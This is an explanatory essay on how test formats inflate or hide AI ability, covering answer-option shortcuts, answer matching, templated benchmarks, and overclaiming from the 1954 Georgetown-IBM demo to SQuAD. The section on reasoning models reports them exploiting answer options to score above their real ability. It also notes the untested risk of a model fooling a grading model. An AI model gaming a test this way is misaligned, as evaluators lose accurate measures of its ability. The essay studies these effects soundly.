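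*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. Under the first, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise implies any complete clause or phrase within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer for half of them.

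McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. All four did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but when it failed they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. Scores that far below chance are stronger evidence of a shortcut than scores at chance, because a model has to follow a wrong rule quite consistently to do so badly. An average over all of HANS would have hidden this, since near-perfect and near-zero scores average to about 50%.

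BERT was a partial exception, correctly rejecting 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that swapped subject and object. Much of the problem probably comes from the training data. MNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 counterexamples, and the models did better on HANS after training on more counterexamples.

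### Answering exams without the questions

Those models had trained on examples from the same dataset as the test. People usually test a chatbot on an exam without first training it on that exam's format, so it has had less opportunity to learn the question writers' habits. To find out how much the options in popular exams reveal, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They then tested it on items it hadn't trained on. The last column corrects its choices-only accuracy for chance.

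| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (how a passage continues) | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

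Adding options lowers the chance level, but it can also add clues. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong answers, raising the number of options from four to ten, and the fine-tuned model did slightly better on it than on MMLU. When a language model wrote all the questions and options in an imitation of MMLU, choices-only accuracy reached 61%. Wrong answers written by a language model may share a style that another model can learn to recognise.

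Attempts to remove the clues have had mixed results. The original TruthfulQA offered several options per question, and Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. TruthfulQA's developers responded with the two-option version in the table. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the answer options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better, with 93% against 87%.

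These results don't show that an ordinary chatbot gets its score this way. Chandak and colleagues caution that a model won't necessarily use an available shortcut, particularly when it can also see the question. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, compared with 41% after fine-tuning, so it would be a mistake to subtract 41 points from another model's MMLU-Pro score. But 41% is a lower bound on what the options reveal, because a better classifier might find clues that this one missed.

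Choices-only success can also involve real knowledge. Someone who knows English history and sees only the options 966, 1066, 1067 and 1166 might guess that the question is about the Norman Conquest and choose 1066. That person has used knowledge of history but hasn't answered the question.

### Answer matching

One way to remove these clues is to hide the options, but this makes grading harder because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. Answer matching, the method that Chandak and colleagues recommend, uses a second language model as the grader. The model under test sees only the question and writes an answer. The grader then sees the question, the written answer and the exam's reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. It only has to recognise, for example, that "nine-tenths" and "0.9" are the same, which doesn't require solving the problem.

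The researchers compared grading methods on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A rule-based program can reliably check answers to these problems, which also exist in a multiple-choice version. The researchers measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If a method and the program each marked half the answers correct, a π of 0.26 would mean that they agreed on 63% of problems, and a π of 0.97 would mean that they agreed on 98.5%.

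| Method | Agreement with true correctness (π) |
|---|---|
| Finding which option the model rates likeliest after the question | 0.07 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Asking about each option separately, true or false | 0.43 |
| A large model judges the written answer, with no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching with a very small model | 0.97 |
| Answer matching with the large model | 0.98 |

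Standard multiple choice agreed poorly, and 85% of its errors were answers it counted as right when the model's written answer was wrong. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often differed on which problems the model had solved.

The 0.26 and 0.97 figures aren't quite comparable, because answer matching and the rule-based program graded the same written answers, whereas the multiple-choice score came from a separate attempt with a different prompt. A model that solves the same problem only some of the time would lower the agreement even if the options gave no help. But that wouldn't explain why the errors were so lopsided.

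Chandak and colleagues also had people grade answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as they agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, models' accuracy fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model tested scored 60%. The rankings also changed, with several of OpenAI's chat models moving up and some open-weight models moving down.

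Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given the options. They typically solved the problem first, then started again or checked each option if their result wasn't listed. The options therefore helped them detect mistakes, as with the student who got 3.2.

The method doesn't suit every test. Many exam questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make sense only with their options. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several right answers, which more than halved the datasets and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. Translations, summaries and proofs can be correct in too many ways to compare with one reference answer. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the grader, for example by giving several answers at once.

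### The same 670 problems with and without options

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on calculations. They introduced AtmosCoder-Bench, in which models answer atmospheric-science problems by writing a program that computes the result. To measure the effect of answer format, they also gave the models each of 670 problems from an existing benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, twice: once with four options, from which the model chose a letter, and once with no options, so that it had to write a program.

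The researchers first counted computed answers as correct if they were within 5% of the reference, then regraded all the answers with a 20% tolerance to check whether near misses explained the difference. The gap in the table is the chance-corrected multiple-choice score minus the score for computed answers at the 20% tolerance.

| Model | Multiple choice | Chance-corrected | Computed, within 5% | Computed, within 20% | Gap (points) |
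|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

(Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 ran with extended reasoning and the others without. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen, the multiple-choice scores come from AtmosSci-Bench's developers.)

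Lucky guesses and near misses account for only a small part of the difference, and faulty answer keys account for more. The 670 problems come from 67 templates with ten sets of numbers each, and Ran and colleagues judged 19 of the templates to have defective keys. With a defective key, a correct calculation counts as wrong, but in multiple choice a model that computes the correct value may still pick the keyed option because it is the closest one listed. Removing the 19 templates raised computed scores by 6 to 18 points but multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. For the three models with the necessary data, the remaining gaps were 12.1 points (GPT-5.5), 15.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 26.7 (DeepSeek-V4-flash). The paper's headline figure, an inflation of 12 to 39 points, combines the results with and without the faulty keys, so 12 to 27 is the better estimate of format's effect.

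The models' responses partly explain the gap. When a model's program gave a badly wrong value, its multiple-choice response often reached the same value and then picked the nearest option. Some responses included a note that the computed value wasn't on the list. Problems with several parts also contributed to the gap, because a single letter could earn full credit while a program had to get every part right. Programs were held to a stricter standard on these problems, so not all of the gap comes from shortcuts.

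Having to write a program might itself have lowered the scores, so Ran and colleagues compared programs with written calculations on AtmosCoder-Bench's own 436 problems, with no answer options in either format. For models that could program competently, scores in the two formats differed by no more than about three points. The programming requirement therefore can't explain the gaps for the stronger models, though it may explain some of the gap for the weakest.

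The same 436 problems let the researchers test whether models had memorised textbook answers. They made five versions with new numbers for each of 346 problems, and five reworded versions of every problem. None of the 16 model configurations did significantly worse on either kind of variant once the researchers had corrected for making many comparisons. In the test with new numbers, the largest drop was 2.9 points. An advantage from memorisation of less than about two points could have escaped notice, but the models were clearly doing most of the calculations afresh. (They answered all these variants by writing programs, so the result doesn't show that multiple-choice scores would hold up as well.)

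The models had more trouble when the physics changed. In 67 "trap" problems, Ran and colleagues altered one condition so that the usual method no longer applied. Even on traps based on problems a model had already solved, failure rates ranged from 3% for the best configuration to 36% for the worst. Several models gave wrong answers that exactly matched what the usual method would produce.

### Reasoning with the options in view

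Models that write out long chains of reasoning have more opportunity to use the answer options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, giving them the options before they reasoned, only afterward, or not at all. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they received the options before reasoning than when they never received them, and reasoning models gained even more.

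Lucky guesses explain only part of this. They would raise the score of OpenAI's o3, for example, from 77% without options to 83%. Raman and colleagues counted accuracy as exploitation only where it exceeded the score a model would reach with lucky guesses, and nearly every model showed some exploitation.

Picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, less than the atmospheric-science results might suggest. Some models could also find clues in the options alone. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance without seeing the questions, and every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model on this options-only test.

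The researchers then made elimination riskier by adding an option equivalent to "none of the above", which was the correct choice in a quarter of four-option questions. This cut the reasoning models' advantage on the options-only test from 12.6 points to 5.3. When models could see the questions but the right answer was missing, one version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the new option 58% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Making the wrong options more difficult worked less reliably, and some models exploited MMLU-Pro's options more easily than MMLU's.

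"Exploitation" may be too harsh a word for some of this behaviour. If a model's result isn't among the options and it then finds and corrects its mistake, it has done some real mathematics, even though the missing option prompted the check. Strict grading may also have widened the gap, because the program that marked free answers rejected some numerical answers that gave too many digits and got the extra ones wrong. Raman and colleagues still consider multiple choice a good guide to performance without options, provided the model finishes reasoning before it sees them.

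### When options hide ability

Multiple choice can also make a model look worse than it is. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, gave seven models the same questions about images in 48 formats, changing only details such as "A." to "(a)" or line breaks to commas. On one benchmark, LLaVA-OV moved from second-last to first, and its accuracy differed by almost 50 points. Some models did badly because their software merged the bracket and the letter into one unit, so the letter they had to output never appeared separately in the question. Newer models varied less. GPT-5.2-mini's scores on another benchmark ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%.

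Rosenthal and colleagues also ranked the models by their free answers and compared the two rankings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.09, 0.52 and 0.67 on three benchmarks. Seven models make 21 pairs, and 0.52 means that about 16 of them were in the same order in both rankings. A language model graded the free answers, and the researchers didn't check its grading on every dataset, so some of the disagreement may come from grading errors.

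A multiple-choice answer also can't show partial knowledge. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand space in video, with questions about distances, routes and room layouts. In a 200-question pilot, GPT-5.4 got 55.5% right with options and 45.0% without them when only fully correct answers counted. But another 20% of its free answers were partly correct. In one, it said that pillows lay side by side in rows but missed that they formed a triangle. Of the questions it got wrong in multiple choice, it got 37% at least partly right in free answers. With half credit for partly correct answers, its free-answer score rose to 55.0%, almost the same as with options.

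Li and colleagues conclude that the options helped the model give answers it couldn't have produced alone. Guessing could also explain the improvement. Random choices score about 31% on the full benchmark, so a model that could produce 45% of the answers on its own and guessed the rest should get about 62% with options, more than GPT-5.4 did. This calculation is too simple, however, because a model can sometimes infer the options when they're hidden. For example, one question asks whether a bicycle could pass between two pillars, so a model can guess "yes" or "no".

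## Templated tasks

A test without answer options can still be narrow if a program wrote its questions by filling slots in a few patterns. The 64,000 possible sentences in GRID, a lip-reading dataset, likewise all come from one pattern. Templates are popular because the program that fills the slots can also work out the right answer, so extra questions take almost no work to write.

### Twenty patterns, 20,000 questions

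Suppose a test has 20 patterns with 1,000 fillings each, and a system gets 80% of the 20,000 questions right. For n independent questions and accuracy p, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], or 0.6 percentage points here. But if the system gets every filling of 16 patterns right and every filling of the other four wrong, there are effectively only 20 independent observations, and the margin is 17.5 points.

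Most tests fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the share of the variation in results that lies between patterns rather than within them. It is 1 if all fillings of a pattern succeed or fail together, and 0 if the pattern makes no difference. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey statistics, which for m fillings per pattern amounts to:

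effective number of questions = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

| ρ | Effective number of questions | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | ±0.6 |
| 0.01 | 1,820 | ±1.8 |
| 0.1 | 198 | ±5.6 |
| 0.74 | 27 | ±15 |
| 1 | 20 | ±17.5 |

Adding more fillings per pattern barely reduces the margin of error. At a ρ of 0.74, even with a million fillings per pattern, the whole test would be equivalent to only 27 independent questions. Spreading the same 20,000 questions over 2,000 patterns would reduce the margin from 15 points to 1.5.

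The wide margins apply to predictions about new patterns of the same kind. If users will only ask questions from these 20 patterns, the right margin is 0.6 points. The correction also assumes that the 20 patterns are a random sample of the patterns that matter, which is rarely true when a designer made them up.

Qiu (2026) measured the value of 0.74 in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, by having a small mathematics model answer school problems generated from templates. About three quarters of the variation lay between templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score from one draw to the next was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a common remedy, raised that only to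 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ.

The correction can change a ranking. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by engineers. They estimate that the questions provide as much information as about 130 independent ones. At 74% accuracy, roughly the top score, this raises the margin of error from one point to seven or eight. The three best models scored within a point of each other, so the test doesn't show which is best.

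### bAbI

One of the best-known templated tests is bAbI, a set of 20 tasks from Facebook's AI laboratory. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, generated its stories with a simulation like an old text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. In a typical story, John enters the playground and picks up a football, and the question is where the football is. Other tasks cover counting, negation, simple deduction and finding a route. The simulated world uses about 150 words and typically has four characters, six places and three objects. Each task has 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions. The researchers set the pass mark at 95%, a threshold they call arbitrary.

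Weston and colleagues designed the tasks as prerequisites, though the paper's title suggests a test of general intelligence. A system that fails one will probably fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, but passing all 20 does not mean a system is close to full reasoning. Weston and colleagues also wanted researchers to show that any successful method worked on real text.

Their best network passed 16 tasks and averaged 93%, but they trained it with labels showing which sentences in each story mattered. A standard network trained without those labels averaged 49%. The best network scored 65% on questions about relative position and 36% on finding a route, and it failed both tasks even with 10,000 training examples.

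Progress was quick. In December 2016 Mikael Henaff and colleagues presented a network that passed all 20 tasks, using 10,000 training examples per task and no hints about which sentences mattered. This was a real advance in tracking a changing situation, but the situations were very simple. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) breaks down 12 of the story tasks and finds only four kinds of event: moving, picking up, dropping and giving. In seven of the 12, characters only move.

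In 2021 Ronen Tamari and colleagues combined these ingredients in ways the original tasks hadn't. General-purpose language models and networks built for bAbI both scored above 99% on the original tasks, but neither succeeded on the new combinations. The researchers blamed the limited variety of the original training data.

### Holding out combinations

A random split of templated questions can't reveal this weakness, because almost every test question has close relatives in the training set. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) compared a random split with splits that kept certain combinations out of training. Its dataset, SCAN, contains all 20,910 commands that a small grammar can form from 13 words. A network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, chosen from six possible ones. For "jump left", it should output a left turn and then a jump.

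| What the test contained | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it only alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it only alone | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", but almost never managed "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because the left-turn action also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained on combinations of it with other actions. Even so, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

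The networks generalised to some extent. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. A network trained on 32 combinations with "jump" handled 88.4% of the others, though a person would have needed only one example.

The fairness of the "jump" test is debatable. As Lake and Baroni acknowledged, training data that include "jump" only on its own give a network little basis for treating it like "walk". A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), therefore tested networks on new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words they had already seen in combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up found more evidence of generalisation but reached the same overall conclusion. Another reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation.

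Later methods closed the gap. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a large improvement on "jump" from a network that handles word order and word meaning separately. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got at least 99% accuracy on every split, including the one with longer sequences. They had an OpenAI language model break each command into smaller ones, using 14 worked examples that showed it how, so people supplied part of the solution. Still, SCAN's 2017 results apply to the networks of that time and don't show a permanent limit of neural networks.

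### Changing the numbers to expose memorised answers

Templates can also make a test harder to pass by memory. If a model has memorised a published question and its answer, changing the numbers makes the memorised answer wrong. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied this to GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions by adding clauses, and created a separate set with added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

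They tested 25 models, all of them now old. The table shows five.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

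Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered it the most. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Two models wrongly subtracted those five from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

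### The statistical objections

The drops from new names and numbers are less impressive than they look, because each original score is based on only 100 questions. Gemma2's original 87% has a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 92%, which just includes its score of 79.1% on the changed questions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova et al., ICLR Blogposts) reports a statistically significant decline in only three of the 25 models, and a significant improvement in one. It also reports weak evidence of an overall decline when models are analyzed in groups.

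The new numbers also tended to be larger. One original problem has 62 toys, while its template allows between 100 and 500. A model could therefore use the right steps and still make more arithmetic mistakes.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. They found significant changes in eight models, before correcting for the number of models tested. In four of those, the effect disappeared when they accounted for the size of the numbers. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was that the models were repeating patterns from training.

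Mirzadeh and colleagues' own data support that reading of Gemma. When they checked the individual calculations in its answers, 98.9% were right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but Gemma's accuracy fell by eight.

Replying to Ivanova and colleagues, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results weren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that a system that truly understood a problem would solve either every renamed version of it or none, so any variation is evidence that the system doesn't understand. This standard is demanding because people also make slips on easy problems, although Mirzadeh and colleagues expect such slips to be rare.

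None of this explains away the irrelevant clauses. Ivanova and colleagues found that those drops were statistically significant for all 25 models.

### Newer models

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its version of the test, so Opus wrote 945 new clauses. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But many of the clauses could reasonably change the answer, such as one noting that some of a basketball player's three-point shots were later confirmed as two-pointers. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant, and on those, accuracy fell by between zero and two points, which could be chance.

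This suggests that much of the original drop came from ambiguous questions, though the filter may have made the test too easy. A language model chose which clauses to keep, so it may have removed the ones that mislead language models. Another model applying the same standard would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops on that larger set were also indistinguishable from zero.

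In other recent work, strong models also coped with these changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems, and only GPT-4o-mini did much worse when the researchers added distracting text. Ran and colleagues found that new numbers and wording barely changed accuracy in atmospheric science.

Harder changes still cause failures. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of competition problems on which frontier models become less accurate after changes that don't affect the answer, although it doesn't show how common such problems are. When De Silva and colleagues reversed the conditions in their maintenance questions so that the original answer became wrong, the leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time.

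### When a templated score transfers

A score on a templated test is good evidence of how a system will do on new questions when the test has many templates, the system hasn't trained on them, and they come from the kind of work that the claim about its ability covers.

Keeping patterns out of training is difficult. GSM-Symbolic's easier and harder templates come from the same 100 problems. When Qiu first divided the templates into two separate sets, at least 28 of the roughly 35 original problems behind the smaller set also had templates in the larger one, so Qiu had to divide them by original problem instead. Publishing a dataset also makes it harder to keep its patterns out of training. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic, warns that the model may have trained on the dataset. Changing the numbers would prevent a model from reusing memorised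 answers, but it could still apply a memorised method for each template.

Tasks from real use tend to be more varied. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. For a typical system, differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results, compared with about 74% for differences between mathematics templates. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. By the formula above, 40 problems from two of the mathematics templates would give about as much as three chosen at random. But all 12 projects are written in Python, so even a precise score is weaker evidence about programming in other languages.

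## From restricted scores to general claims and forecasts

Few people who hear about a test score have read the paper behind it. The methods section describes any restriction in full, the abstract shortens that description to a phrase, and headlines usually give the accuracy without the phrase. A forecaster who plots the accuracy may never have heard of the restriction. Others may know about a restriction but ignore it, as many people did after a famous demonstration of machine translation.

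### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and a computer printed them in English. Léon Dostert, a language scholar at Georgetown University, had arranged the experiment with IBM, and his colleague Paul Garvin had worked out the language rules. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reports that the computer translated more than sixty sentences and calls the result "an unqualified success".

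According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system's dictionary had only 250 entries, some of them just stems or endings, and none had more than two English equivalents. Six rules chose between the equivalents and arranged the words. For example, the stem "ugl-" could mean "coal" or "angle", and its code made the program check the next entry. The ending "-a" had a code that selected the second equivalent, so "ugla" became "of angle", while the ending "-ya" selected "coal".

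Such simple rules were enough because Dostert and Garvin had chosen the sentences. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or joined two clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so they picked sentences whose English translations hardly needed these words.

Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, as in "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". With a larger dictionary, the system could have translated more sentences of the same form. The sentences on general subjects depended on codes written specifically for them. Newspapers mostly quoted these general sentences, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", so the examples that most impressed readers were the weakest evidence of how well the system could translate new text.

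Dostert predicted that electronic translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages "five, perhaps three years hence", though he said nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. He estimated that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as 100 rules. Newspapers reported a more ambitious claim, that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words for "free translation".

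In the demonstration, six rules covered 250 entries. At that ratio, 20,000 words would need 480 rules, so the newspapers' version required each rule to cover nearly five times as many words. Even 480 would have been a guess, because nobody can tell from a test on chosen sentences how many new problems other sentences will cause. Dostert's forecast went far beyond the conditions of his experiment, whereas the goals for Harpy, the speech recogniser of the 1970s, included its artificial grammar.

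### What the newspapers reported

The press reported how small the experiment was. *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954), in the New York Herald Tribune, gave the vocabulary size in its first sentence. *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954), in Chemical and Engineering News, mentioned the six rules and roughly sixty sentences, along with Dostert's estimate of 100 rules. On the front page of the New York Times, Plumb (1954) wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that the system had "only 250 words", but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number it could store.

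Plumb was right about storage, since the computer's memory could hold about a million short words. The main obstacle was that each added word can have several meanings, and the right one may depend on any other word in the sentence. The six rules looked only at neighbouring entries. Readers who knew about the 250 words could still conclude that the only remaining work was to enter a dictionary. By February, a Toronto newspaper had run the headline "Electronic translations possible in five years", according to the list of press reports in *Georgetown-IBM experiment*.

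Some writers were more careful. A week after the demonstration, an editorial in the Christian Science Monitor pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words. Dostert himself called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights.

The demonstration probably did not cause Dostert's optimism. He had gone to a conference on machine translation in June 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that it was possible. He then set up the experiment to show that it could be done, so he might well have made a similar forecast without the demonstration.

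### Funding and the ALPAC report

Georgetown later received about $400,000 for machine translation over three years, followed by nearly $1.5 million. Hutchins calls this funding the immediate result of the demonstration, but his earlier account, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004), makes the link look weaker. It reports that official support for further research came only in June 1956 and seemed at the time to be a response to Soviet interest in the subject. The money came from the CIA, whose director was a good friend of Dostert's.

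The demonstration may have contributed indirectly to the funding. Soviet researchers had read about it, and by 1956 they had their own small system, with about 1,000 words in each language. But the evidence that sixty well-chosen sentences led to the funding is mainly the order of events and the judgement of later commentators.

With the new funding, Georgetown's researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. Their later systems had to handle ordinary scientific articles, and the results were much worse. In 1964 the agencies paying for this research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, chaired by John Pierce, the Bell Labs engineer who also criticized speech recognition research.

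The ALPAC report (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was likely soon. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, which made the process slightly slower and more expensive than human translation. In a separate test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension.

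ALPAC printed samples from four systems of the mid-1960s. One system, essentially Georgetown's, translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets" and left many words in Russian. The report compared these samples with sentences from the 1954 system and noted that the older sentences were more readable. It called early translations of simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

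Hutchins considers the comparison unfair because the 1954 system was a showcase built for a small set of sentences. That is a good reason not to conclude that machine translation had got worse. But ALPAC did describe the early text as "simple, or selected", and its comparison shows how little anyone could infer about the later task from the first result. The committee did not accuse anyone of fraud, and in a draft of the same passage, Pierce (1965) rejected a commentator's description of the early workers as "charlatans and crooks".

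### "Computers are getting better than humans at reading"

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft announced that their systems had beaten people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Each SQuAD question comes with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer is always a run of words in that paragraph. A 120-word paragraph contains 7,260 such runs, but most are obviously not answers. If the question starts with "when" and the paragraph contains three dates, a system that can recognise dates has only three plausible answers to choose from.

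The systems' lead was very small. Alibaba's system gave exactly the right words for 82.44% of questions and Microsoft's for 82.65%, while the human score was 82.304%. The test has about 9,500 questions, so Alibaba led by about 13 of them, well within the margin of error. On SQuAD's other measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, people still scored higher, at 91.2%, compared with 88.6% for Alibaba and 88.5% for Microsoft.

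Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) explains how exact matching could penalise people. When asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, one person answered "Edinburgh" and two others answered "Scottish Parliament building". All three had understood the paragraph, but their disagreement lowered the human score. The participants were crowdworkers who earned six cents per answer and were encouraged to take about 24 seconds.

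Many accounts left out the restriction. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI model tops humans in reading comprehension* quotes the company's chief language scientist, Luo Si, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that the system had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset, including the training questions. Lee (2018), in *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*, wrote "The robots are coming" and listed chess, Go and now basic reading comprehension as defeats for humans.

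Luo also told reporters that machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy, and forecast that the technology could reduce the need for human input "in an unprecedented way". But on SQuAD, a system can answer the rain question only if someone has given it a paragraph containing the answer. Li's *Artificial intelligence bot beats humans at reading in a first for machines* carried a subheading about bots replacing people in customer service jobs.

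Luo may not have based this forecast on the test score either. Alibaba had already used the underlying technology for several years to answer customers during its annual shopping festival. Luo may have been thinking of that experience, which was better evidence about customer service than a 0.1-point lead on Wikipedia questions.

Other reports mentioned the restriction. World Economic Forum's *These robots beat humans in the Stanford reading test* (2018) explained that each answer was a span of the given text. O'Brien's *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018) reported that Microsoft's system chose the wrong player when asked which Carolina Panthers player had made the most interceptions, apparently because it couldn't work out that seven was more than four. It also quoted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who wrote that computers were "still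 a long way" from reading general text as people do. Microsoft later acknowledged that such systems did less well on specialised documents.

### Mind reading

The 2020 sentence decoder of Makin, Moses and Chang, which had a 3% word error rate, is a clearer example of a restriction becoming less prominent as a result reaches the public. The abstract shortens the paper's description of the repeated sentences to "a set of 30–50 sentences", which is accurate but easy to miss.

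The subheading of The Independent's *Artificial intelligence translates thoughts into text using brain implant* described a "mind-reading AI" with 97% accuracy. *Researchers take another step closer to mind-reading computer* (Yirka, 2020) mentions the 250-word vocabulary limit only in its last paragraph. "Mind reading" would have been misleading even without the sentence list, because the participants were speaking aloud.

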